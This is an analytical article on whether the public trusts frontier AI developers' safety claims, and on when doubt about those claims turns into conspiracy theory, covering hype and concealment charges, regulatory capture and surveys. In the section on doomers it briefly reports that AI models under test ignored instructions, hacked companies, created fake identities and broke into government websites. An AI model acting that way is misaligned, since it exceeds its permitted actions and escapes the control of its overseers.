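# Public trust in AI developers' safety claims, and the belief that AI risk is hype or a plot

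## What a safety claim is, and when doubt about it becomes a conspiracy theory

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general AI models and are known in the field as frontier developers. They regularly make safety claims, which are public statements about how dangerous their systems are or how well they manage the danger. Outsiders can rarely check these claims fully, because the developers own the systems, run most of the tests and choose what to publish. Most people therefore have to decide how much to trust what the developers say, and many don't trust it. Some think developers exaggerate the danger to sell products or win favourable laws, while others think developers know of dangers and keep quiet about them. Either suspicion can be as ordinary as a shopper's doubts about an advertisement, but it can also grow into a belief in a secret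 plot between laboratories, rich donors and governments.

Safety claims include risk warnings and safety assurances. A risk warning is a claim that a system, or AI in general, is or may become dangerous. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A safety assurance is a claim that a danger is under control, or a promise to keep it under control. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research, over four years, on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people.

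A reader can believe a company's warning that AI could cause human extinction, but doubt that the company will keep an expensive safety promise under commercial pressure. Another can think the talk of extinction is for show, yet trust OpenAI to stop its chatbot from giving out recipes for poison. Both might say "I don't trust AI companies on safety", but they would disagree about nearly everything that follows from it, including whether AI needs stricter laws.

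### Trust and distrust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Much later research, including some on AI, starts from this definition. The last condition matters a lot for AI, because someone who accepts a safety claim only after an independent laboratory has repeated the test is not really trusting the company. That need not be a problem, since the paper also points out that people can cooperate without trust where outside controls punish deceit.

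They trace trustworthiness to three things. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so a firm may be superb at training models and poor at foreseeing what criminals will do with them. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the trusting party, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, which people judge partly by whether deeds match words. A firm that pursued profit at any cost would be consistent but would still lack integrity to anyone who rejects that principle. A firm can rate high on one of the three and low on the others. "I don't trust OpenAI" can therefore mean that its engineers cannot control what they build, that it would put revenue before the public, or that it says things it does not believe, and only the last is an accusation of lying.

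Mayer and colleagues built the model for two parties in a working relationship, such as an employee and a manager, so it applies less clearly to a citizen and a company whose staff she will never meet. They expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before there is much evidence of benevolence. Most people never get past that stage with a frontier developer, so if the model applies here at all, broken promises should do unusual damage to trust in the developer.

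A person can lack trust in someone without distrusting them. In an example from the Institute for Public Relations, an employee has no particular confidence in colleagues she occasionally passes in the corridor, but feels no need to watch them either. She may also trust her managers in some respects and actively distrust them in others. A survey of 583 employees that the institute describes found that trust and distrust were distinct attitudes. Some researchers instead treat them as opposite ends of one scale. *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) places Mayer and colleagues in this group, and contrasts such models with one in which trust and distrust vary independently.

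The model with two scales seems more useful for reactions to AI. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), a study of Reddit posts, defines distrust as active suspicion and negative expectations, which grow out of worries about unreliability, deception or harm. Someone who merely lacks trust in a company can be indifferent to a new safety claim, but someone who actively distrusts the company may count the claim as further evidence against it, taking a warning as hype or a reassurance as a cover-up. Issuing more statements is therefore unlikely to help with people who actively distrust the company.

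### What makes something a conspiracy theory

Douglas and Sutton (2023), in *What Are Conspiracy Theories?*, define a conspiracy theory as the belief that at least two parties have secretly worked together to bring about something that concerns the public but isn't publicly known. They derive several features from this definition. Conspiracy theories oppose the accepted account of events and describe harmful or forbidden acts. They attribute the outcome to particular people rather than impersonal forces, which separates them from much harsh criticism of the AI industry. For example, the claim that "competition pushes every company to release models too early" attributes early releases to market pressure. People also share conspiracy theories for social purposes, such as building a common identity. Finally, the theories are epistemically risky, meaning that as a class they are more likely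 to be false than other beliefs, though any one of them may be true.

Other definitions differ in detail. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event in which a small group acting in secret plays a significant causal role. It adds that the plotters need not be all-powerful, since they need secrecy because others could stop them. *What is so special about conspiracy theories?* (Nera and Schöpfer, 2023) proposes defining one as a claim that some group lies pervasively to the public to carry out a harmful, self-serving agenda. The paper counts the definition's neutrality about truth as an advantage. None of the three definitions requires a conspiracy theory to be false.

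Douglas (2025) observes in *Antecedents and consequences of science-related conspiracy beliefs* that people who believe in plots by scientists assume the scientists have the competence and power to carry them out. Someone who believes in a plot by AI companies must likewise have fairly high trust in the companies' ability, but very little in their benevolence and integrity.

### Hype and concealment

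Developers are accused both of hype, which means knowingly exaggerating AI's dangers or powers for gain, and of concealment, which means hiding dangers they know about. A number of critics have argued versions of the hype charge in print. The two charges contradict each other when applied to the same danger at the same time, since a company cannot hide a danger it has made up. People can still hold both by applying them to different dangers, for example by saying that companies exaggerate the risk of extinction to distract from harms they are already causing.

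Douglas distinguishes "denialist" conspiracy theories, such as the belief that climate change is a hoax, from "warmist" ones, such as the belief that oil companies suppress climate research. Denialist beliefs are associated with low support for measures against warming, and warmist beliefs with greater support. The charge that developers hype AI risk may similarly go with opposition to AI rules, and the charge that they conceal it with support for them. The analogy is limited because climate scientists issue the warnings and oil companies sell the oil, whereas an AI developer often warns about the product it sells, so a listener cannot simply side with the warner against the seller.

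### Does the label count against a theory?

Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Karl Popper accepted that conspiracies occur but thought that few succeed, because few things turn out as anyone intended. His remarks drew little criticism until Charles Pigden answered them in 1995, and Keeley's paper followed four years later. Dentith and Keeley, in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, describe a sharp division since then between generalists and particularists. Generalists accept that people conspire but hold that what we call conspiracy theories are unwarranted on their face. Particularists hold that we have to judge each theory on its evidence, and that being a conspiracy theory doesn't by itself make it unwarranted.

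Much of this disagreement is about which theories count as conspiracy theories. If the term covers every explanation that involves a conspiracy, it includes the standard histories of Watergate and of the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. If it covers only what people call conspiracy theories in public argument, the class has a much worse record, partly because theories tend to lose the name once someone proves them. Keeley listed five marks of an unwarranted theory: it contradicts an official account, alleges a nefarious aim, ties together unrelated events, concerns a well-kept secret, and relies on stray facts that the official account leaves out. He then conceded that Watergate and Iran-Contra have all five. A poor record for the class justifies giving a new theory low odds at first, but it doesn't justify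 refusing to examine it.

The cigarette industry shows why calling a belief a conspiracy theory does not refute it. In December 1953 the heads of the large American tobacco companies met in a New York hotel to plan their answer to new research that tied smoking to cancer. The next month the industry gave a safety assurance in a joint advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, which said it believed its products were not injurious to health and promised money for research. Internal papers made public through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s showed how much the companies had known. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found in *United States v. Philip Morris* that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. A smoker who said in 1965 that the companies knew of the dangers and were hiding them together was right, even though his belief was a conspiracy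 theory by Douglas and Sutton's definition.

The tobacco case is a precedent for the charge that AI companies conceal dangers, but it doesn't support the charge of hype, because the tobacco companies denied a danger. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but the companies' own knowledge of the danger stayed hidden until their papers came out some thirty years later. Similarly, outsiders with enough access to an AI model can test whether it does dangerous things, but it may take a leak or a court order to establish what its makers privately believe.

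RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), a commentary by the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung, predicted that AI would attract conspiracy theories because nobody can fully explain how the models reach their answers and because many people already distrust the large firms and government bodies that make them. Psychologists have since begun to build scales to measure these beliefs. Yeung recommended a popular remedy, which is to run messaging campaigns early and often with true accounts of how AI works. This is reasonable advice when a theory is false, but somebody first has to find out whether it is. In 1965, for example, a campaign to restore confidence in cigarette makers would have done harm.

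### Four tests

The definitions suggest three questions about any accusation against a developer. The first is whether the accuser alleges knowing deception or only a motive that might bias the company's judgement. The second is whether the accusation involves knowledge or plans hidden from the public. The third is how much coordination it would require, whether inside one firm or between rivals and governments. An accusation that involves knowing deception, secrecy and coordination is a conspiracy theory, though it may still be true.

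The fourth test is whether the speaker lets contrary evidence count, though it is easy to apply this test unfairly. Keeley thinks the real fault of a conspiracy theory is how many people and institutions one has to disbelieve as confirmation fails to turn up, not, as people often complain, that nothing could falsify it. A physicist can assume that neutrinos are not trying to avoid detection, but nobody investigating Richard Nixon could assume the same of the White House. An investigator who gave up on Watergate at the first contrary evidence would have given up on a true theory.

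His example is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. On one theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms knew of the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their failure. That conspiracy would be small and not absurd. But the FBI investigated and reported nothing of the kind, so believers have to conclude that the FBI is part of the cover-up. They have to add journalists too, who must have come across the truth but published nothing. Each addition answers an objection but makes the theory harder to believe. It is useful for someone who doubts an AI company to ask who else would have to be lying.

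The statement "the company profits from sounding dangerous, so discount what it says" is ordinary source criticism, not a conspiracy theory. People who profit from a belief can hold it sincerely, the profit motive is public, nobody has to coordinate with anybody, and a good independent test would remove the need for the discount. Mayer and colleagues cite the Yale studies of persuasion from the early 1950s for the same principle, that a source with something to gain by lying looks less trustworthy. The discount should also apply to assurances, since a company profits from sounding safe too. The profit motive is only a reason to trust a claim less, and someone who concludes from it that the claim is false has made a mistake in reasoning, though this is not yet a conspiracy theory.

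Doubt about a safety claim becomes a conspiracy theory when it holds that the company knows its model is harmless and pretends otherwise. This is the strict form of the charge of hype. It alleges intent, and the proof would lie in knowledge that the company keeps to itself. A lone executive who talks up a model is a liar rather than a conspirator, but a company that publishes alarming test results for a model it knows is harmless needs help from the people who ran the tests. That takes little coordination, and conspiracy theories this small sometimes turn out to be true. Outsiders can test whether the model is harmless, even if they can't test what the company knows. If independent researchers get the same dangerous behaviour from the same model, the charge fails, whatever the company's motives. If they cannot, the charge gains some support, although an honest error by the company would explain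 the result just as well.

The claim that "laboratories, donors and officials invented extinction risk to ban open models" requires far more. (Open models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.) Competing companies, philanthropists and civil servants would all have had to agree on a fiction and maintain it, along with the university researchers who signed the 2023 statement and had no product to protect. The idea is also too old for them to have invented, since Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. A speaker can drop "invented" and make the more modest claim that some companies exploit an old fear to obtain rules that burden smaller rivals. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. It can happen through open lobbying, and even if the fear is well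 founded. A speaker who keeps "invented" and includes the university researchers in the plot is repeating the Oklahoma pattern.

Finally, "the companies are hiding that their systems are already out of control" is the broadest accusation of concealment. Anyone who makes it is alleging intent, secrecy and coordination among competitors, any of whom might gain by exposing the others. Keeley would add that large organisations leak because the people in them have their own agendas. The tobacco case weakens both objections, since those competitors did coordinate and many of their papers stayed private for about forty years. The claim should therefore be judged mainly by how the speaker treats evidence. Suppose a company itself reports that one of its systems escaped its controls. The report gives some support to "out of control" and counts against "hiding", and a reasonable believer would revise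 the claim in both respects. If he instead takes the report as proof that the company is hiding something worse, and would have taken silence as proof of the same thing, evidence no longer affects what he believes. He would do better with a narrower accusation, that a particular company knew of a particular incident on a given date and agreed internally to tell nobody. That is still a conspiracy theory, but dated documents could settle it.

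## The published argument that AI risk is a sales pitch or a bid for power

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay about critics who help sell the things they attack. They believe a maker's boast that a product will change everything, and add only that the change will be terrible. Vinsel called this "criti-hype". He was complaining about academics and journalists. *Start Where the Pain Is*, a notice from the National Education Policy Center, describes his objection in 2024 that scholars who denounce the harms of technology still choose to study the newest inventions, which few people use yet. But when Vinsel appeared on a Vice podcast, the introduction presented talk of ruin by AI as a sales pitch.

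The companies became the main target in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The one-sentence extinction statement followed in May. By then, Nirit Weiss-Blatt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt, had set out much of the case that critics still make. She argued that Sam Altman of OpenAI was frightening people in order to market real products. She thought the campaigners Tristan Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky were worse, because fear was their only product. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* was less harsh. It noted that Musk and the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried got publicity from predicting an AI apocalypse, but accepted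 that they might believe it.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the argument a theoretical basis by tracing the pursuit of general AI to a family of ideologies ranging from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that the people who promise utopia and the people who fear extinction both draw on these ideologies, and that both treat building a godlike machine as the central event of history.

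By 2026 the argument had supporters who agreed on little else. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote *The Psychology of AI Doom* in The Batch, wants lawmakers to leave open models alone. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, wants stricter rules for the AI already in use. Its head of journalism made the argument in April 2026 in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants much more work on AI safety and blames the people who are most vocal about it. The technology journalist Karl Bode thinks the American government is too corrupt to regulate anything well.

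The published arguments also conflate at least five claims: that calling AI dangerous advertises its power, that talk of future harm distracts from present harm, that regulation shuts out rivals, that rich donors fund a coordinated network, and that people who believe in AI risk are a sect. Some of these claims are much better supported than others, and each could be true or false independently of the rest.

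### Danger advertises power

A company that says its product could end civilisation is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Power attracts investors, recruits and customers, so the warning helps sales. Brian Merchant made this argument in a Los Angeles Times column that Techdirt quotes, saying that a firm that sells fearsome power need not worry about scaring off customers. Joseph Bernstein had said something similar about social media, arguing that alarm over Facebook's power to sway elections made it look good to advertisers, who would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) extend the point to protesters, arguing that people who treat "AI" as a single autonomous menace repeat the companies' own account of it and so raise its market value.

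Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* gives an example from June 2026, when news reports said that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. The company's post said only that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, and it warned that a slowdown might just let the least cautious developers catch up. Bode calls the headlines free marketing ahead of a stock-market listing. Anthropic probably did get free publicity, but that doesn't show that it issued the warning for that purpose, as the charge of hype claims.

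In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that the people warning about AI are mostly sincere and mostly independent of the companies, but have still helped the companies enormously. By announcing that general AI was near, he argues, they gave the firms free publicity and helped persuade the American government that it could not do without the models. If he is right, warnings can inflate an industry without anybody lying, so there is good reason to be careful about warnings without inferring that the people who give them are frauds.

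The best reply to the stronger claim is that if fear sold AI, more of the people selling AI would use it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about general AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called it overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips and has perhaps gained more from the boom than any other, has compared the technology to a microwave oven. Altman's record doesn't fit the claim either. He wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In September 2024, when he was running a very valuable company, he published an essay on the coming age of intelligence that didn't mention extinction.

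A critic can answer that a young laboratory needs fear to attract money and talent and can drop it once it has both. Altman's public statements fit this account about as well as the alternative, that he was sincere in 2015 and grew cautious as investors and regulators started to listen. Kayser-Bril adds that the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe and never tried to advertise it. He means the comparison as a criticism, but it suggests that fear is a poor sales pitch, since reactor builders had a fearsome power to sell and evidently expected fear to hurt sales.

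### How much a self-interested warning is worth

Even if fear helped sales a bit, a company's warnings would still carry some information, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose that 20 of 100 possible dangers are real, so a listener starts by giving each a probability of 20%. A company warns about a real danger with probability 0.9 and, because alarm is good publicity, about an unreal one with probability 0.6. It therefore warns about 18 real dangers and 48 unreal ones. Since 18 of its 66 warnings are true, hearing one raises the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%. Now suppose that warnings reduce the company's sales, so it warns about unreal dangers with probability 0.2. It still warns about 18 real dangers but only 16 unreal ones, so hearing a warning raises the listener's estimate to about 53%.

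These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI companies warn about dangers that don't exist. The strength of a warning as evidence depends on the ratio between the probability that the company warns when the danger is real and the probability that it warns when it isn't. At 0.9 against 0.6 a warning is weak evidence, at 0.9 against 0.2 it is fairly strong, and if the two are equal it is no evidence at all. For a warning to count as evidence *against* a danger, the company would have to warn more often when the danger is unreal than when it is real. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the estimated chance that the danger is real falls from 20% to about 11%. A company would behave like that if it hid its real dangers and advertised imaginary ones. But a wish for publicity gives it a reason to warn whether or not the danger is real. That raises the rate of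 false warnings without lowering the rate of true ones, so it makes the company's warnings weaker evidence of danger but doesn't turn them into evidence of safety.

The second case in the calculation is what economists call a costly signal, an act costly enough that people with nothing to signal wouldn't bother with it. Anthropic's move to sell shares to the public in 2026 gives some evidence of whether AI warnings are costly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* reports that the draft prospectus gave about 80 of its 261 main pages to risks and 48 to the business. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the investment analyst Trevor Noren said the talk of misbehaving models gave retail investors every reason to question the company's path. When the filing became public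 in October, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, ranked its risk factors among the most extreme in the history of such listings.

The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing were less costly to the company than they look. American securities law punishes companies much more readily for leaving out a serious risk than for dwelling on one, so lawyers pad these sections. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, says more mildly in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of them. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and also has a rocket business to describe, spent only about 38 pages on risk under the same law, so some of Anthropic's length was probably a choice. Anthropic was also seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its last private one,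 which suggests that its warnings had not scared investors off but doesn't show that they attracted any.

Holding back a finished product is a better candidate for a costly signal, because the company gives up revenue. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI did this in September 2026 with a model that had done badly in safety evaluations. Sceptics can still argue that the publicity makes up for the lost revenue, as they did about GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

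### Future harm distracts from present harm

Gebru told a meeting in June 2023 that talk of existential threats was a diversion by the same people who put their money into AI companies. An editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument that year. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also attributes the argument to Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal and Shoshana Zuboff, the author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The harms that concern these critics include biased decisions, false information, loss of privacy, and the concentration of economic power in a few firms. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) use the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for the fears that draw attention away from these harms, meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the ones we've got.

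Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument as explicit premises. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves
- it lets companies frame the discussion around the future
- it leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet

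A further premise is that these effects, if they occur, draw effort away from present harms.

The paper finds most of this argument unsupported. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT explains that growth better than worry about AI risk does, and it also explains the worry. Executives do dominate policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives, who dominated theirs too, played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes from the largest models, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers who discount Altman's claims because of his interests have reason to discount Uuk's a little too, but they can check the vetoed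 bill for themselves.

But most of the rebuttal's evidence shows only that attention to present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction was growing. It doesn't rule out the critics' claim, because attention to present harms might have been greater without that talk. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped to write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, says that Congress gives a technology one burst of attention and then moves on. If he is right, law-making time is fixed, even if public concern isn't. Newsom's bills are some evidence against this for California, but little evidence either way about Washington. Experiments have since tested the causal question more directly, at least for ordinary readers, by measuring whether reading about extinction makes them care less about present harms.

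Kayser-Bril bases his argument on the order of events. American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech, praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months, he says, was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. He wonders whether the chief executives agreed on this in a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, as the tobacco companies had at the Plaza Hotel, but concludes it is more likely that each saw the power of the story and used it. That leaves a claim about motive, not conspiracy. The sequence he describes is evidence that the framing changed, but only weak evidence about why, because ChatGPT had come out in between and changed many people's minds about what AI might do.

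Companies can use the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems deserve full attention and that predictions about future AI are speculative. Meta was training frontier models at the time, so rules for them would have applied to it.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They accept that long-term risks matter, but they object to multiplying a small probability of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people. Under this method, they argue, no present harm can outrank the future one, however speculative the probability, and violations of rights count for almost nothing. They add that the method favours dangers with short chains of causes that are easy to model. It gives much less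 attention to a slower route to the same catastrophe, in which abuses of rights erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a threat.

This is a good objection to some longtermists, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected loss of about 80 million people. A critic then has to argue about AI itself, either that the probability is far below 1% or that nothing we do now would change it.

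### Regulation shuts out rivals and open models

Regulation can favor large firms in ways that are old and well understood. Obeying a rule has a fixed cost, so an audit that a giant firm can easily afford might put a start-up out of business. Developers of open models would also find it hard to obey a rule that holds them responsible for misuse, because anyone can download and change their models. And lawmakers who don't understand a technology ask the people who build it for advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies to AI the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire their own regulation and have it run mainly for their benefit. AI meets all three conditions that, according to the paper, make regulatory capture most likely: the technology moves fast, firms know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

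There is also some direct evidence. Altman urged Congress in 2023 to require companies to get licences for advanced AI, and the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that only a few companies could meet the requirements and that licensing would entrench them. Schneier and Sanders made the same complaint about rules that Altman and Zuckerberg were promoting. Ng says in The Batch that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open models.

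How firms responded to proposed binding rules gives the critics less support. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed, which was aimed at the largest developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like picking winners. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that rules which apply only to the most powerful models put costs on rich companies and spare everyone else. Venkatasubramanian answered that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage. They could both be right about different rules, since a safety test that applies only above a very large training budget burdens the leaders, while a licence that any serious competitor must obtain protects them.

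Critics sometimes defend the capture claim in a way that can't be tested. The *Nature* editorial held that talk of doom weakens calls for regulation, whereas Ng holds that it leads to too much regulation. Bode combines the two views, arguing that companies want to write rules that permit their own abuses and hurt smaller or foreign rivals. They may well want this, but if supporting a bill is treated as capture and opposing it as escaping oversight, no lobbying record could count in a firm's favour. It's better to take one bill at a time and ask who would pay for it, who drafted it, and what the firms said about it in private. Politicians have used the capture claim against very different rules without asking these questions.

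Regulatory capture is not evidence for or against the danger of AI. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that American Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits are a good reason to read the law carefully, but they have no bearing on whether alcohol does harm.

### Rich donors fund a coordinated network

In October 2023, the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that received nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. The three senators leading AI legislation under Majority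 Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

The think tanks got far more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million in two grants, and RAND received more than $15 million in 2023 alone. Open Philanthropy also had close links to the companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. One of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

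Critics inferred that the donors were steering Congress towards remote dangers and licensing rules that would suit companies the donors had a stake in. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on issues where their funders have policy interests, and this seems right whatever one thinks of the policies. Levine replied that Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. A 1970 federal law allows outside bodies to pay for congressional fellows, and he and Levine both pointed out that others do so, including the American Association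 for the Advancement of Science.

Later accounts made the network sound more secret. Four days after the article appeared, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that the organisation was wielding influence "covertly". The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, which has promoted theories of communist conspiracy since the 1950s, described the network as having "tentacles". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the story in 2025, during a dispute over the sale of advanced chips to China.

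Most of the arrangement was public, however. Politico identified fellows from Horizon's own website, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the programme and named its first funder. A few things were less open. Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant. According to a 2022 planning document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. That is in some tension with Zwetsloot's account, though the document also said the fellowship expected no particular worldview. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to a network of policy groups and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was unfinished, though by his own account Alstott had already shown it to about 40 congressional staffers of both parties.

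Politico's reporting shows a lot of coordination and a little secrecy, but no evidence of knowing deception. The critics it quotes call the fears speculative, and none of them says that the donors secretly think AI is harmless. People who spend $97 million on a research centre probably believe in what it studies. The reporting supports a narrower conclusion, that when one donor pays for a large share of the experts whom lawmakers meet, lawmakers will hear the donor's worry more often than its support among experts would justify, even if every expert is honest. Senators should therefore be wary of judging expert opinion by the number of worried experts they meet in Washington, but should still listen to the arguments.

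### The believers are a sect

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "AI doomism" was becoming hard to distinguish from an apocalyptic religion. In a Techdirt checklist, Weiss-Blatt described a doomer as someone who invents scenarios without evidence, has read too much science fiction, thinks that only he and a few chosen others can prevent disaster, and wants your money. She expects doomers never to admit they were wrong when the disaster doesn't arrive. If this is right, we should treat their predictions like other prophecies, and it hardly matters whether anyone profits from them.

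Many colourful details fit the description. Many of the ideas were developed on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. One user suggested that a future AI might torture people who had failed to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and said that the idea had given members nightmares. Between 2010 and 2015 he also wrote a 122-chapter Harry Potter novel to teach his style of reasoning. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has complained in an essay about company leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) quotes the remark and finds him doing the same later in the essay. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promises of salvation and threats of apocalypse together make general AI seem urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it.

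None of this shows that the belief is false. New Lines Magazine tells the LessWrong story at length and concludes only that ideas from an obsessive community deserve ordinary scepticism. The central idea is also older than the community. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had no forum and no AI company, argued that a machine able to improve its own design could set off a rapid series of further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

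People outside the forum are worried too. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 largely so that he could criticise the industry freely, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, shares his concern. Schneier and Sanders suspect that such researchers are invested in the idea that their creations have no limits. They may be, but that is a much weaker motive than a shareholder's, and LeCun, who helped create the same methods, came to the opposite view. Ng suggests another mechanism, in which people who win attention with a mild warning make a stronger one next time and then feel bound to stay consistent. This must happen to some of the people who warn about AI, and presumably to some professional sceptics too.

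The checkable part of Weiss-Blatt's argument is her charge that the believers ignore failed predictions. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who judges almost all of the doomers' forecasts wrong. In the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that forecasts of general AI within two or three years were implausible, and that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models acted autonomously. A year later, the Los Angeles Times reported a series of incidents in which AI models under test had ignored instructions, hacked companies, created fake identities and broken into government websites. These incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone, and people who gave early dates for that may yet be proved wrong. But one of the doomers' central predictions was that AI systems would do things their makers didn't intend, and even things they had forbidden, and it has held up much better than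 Mock's verdict implies. Bode would say that a program that escapes control is a badly made product and that prosecutors should go after the people who built it, and most people who worry about AI could agree with him.

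## Opinion surveys: how far the public trusts AI companies

The people who accuse AI companies of hype in print are mostly writers, researchers and politicians, so opinion surveys are a better guide to what everyone else believes. Pollsters ran many of these surveys in 2025 and 2026, and most found that few people trust AI companies with important decisions. The reasons are less clear, because pollsters have seldom asked what people think of the companies' safety claims.

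The largest of these surveys is Anthropic's own. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results the following June. AI companies had the lowest share for any group, with 15% of respondents saying they trusted them to make decisions about the development and use of AI. The share was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

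Anthropic is one of the companies that people were judging, and it has an interest in the other results too. The page that reports them promotes Anthropic's proposal for mandatory independent safety tests, which fits the finding that the public trusts independent experts most. Whoever pays for a survey chooses the questions and decides what to publish. Still, an AI company has no obvious reason to invent a low score for AI companies, and other pollsters have also found plenty of distrust.

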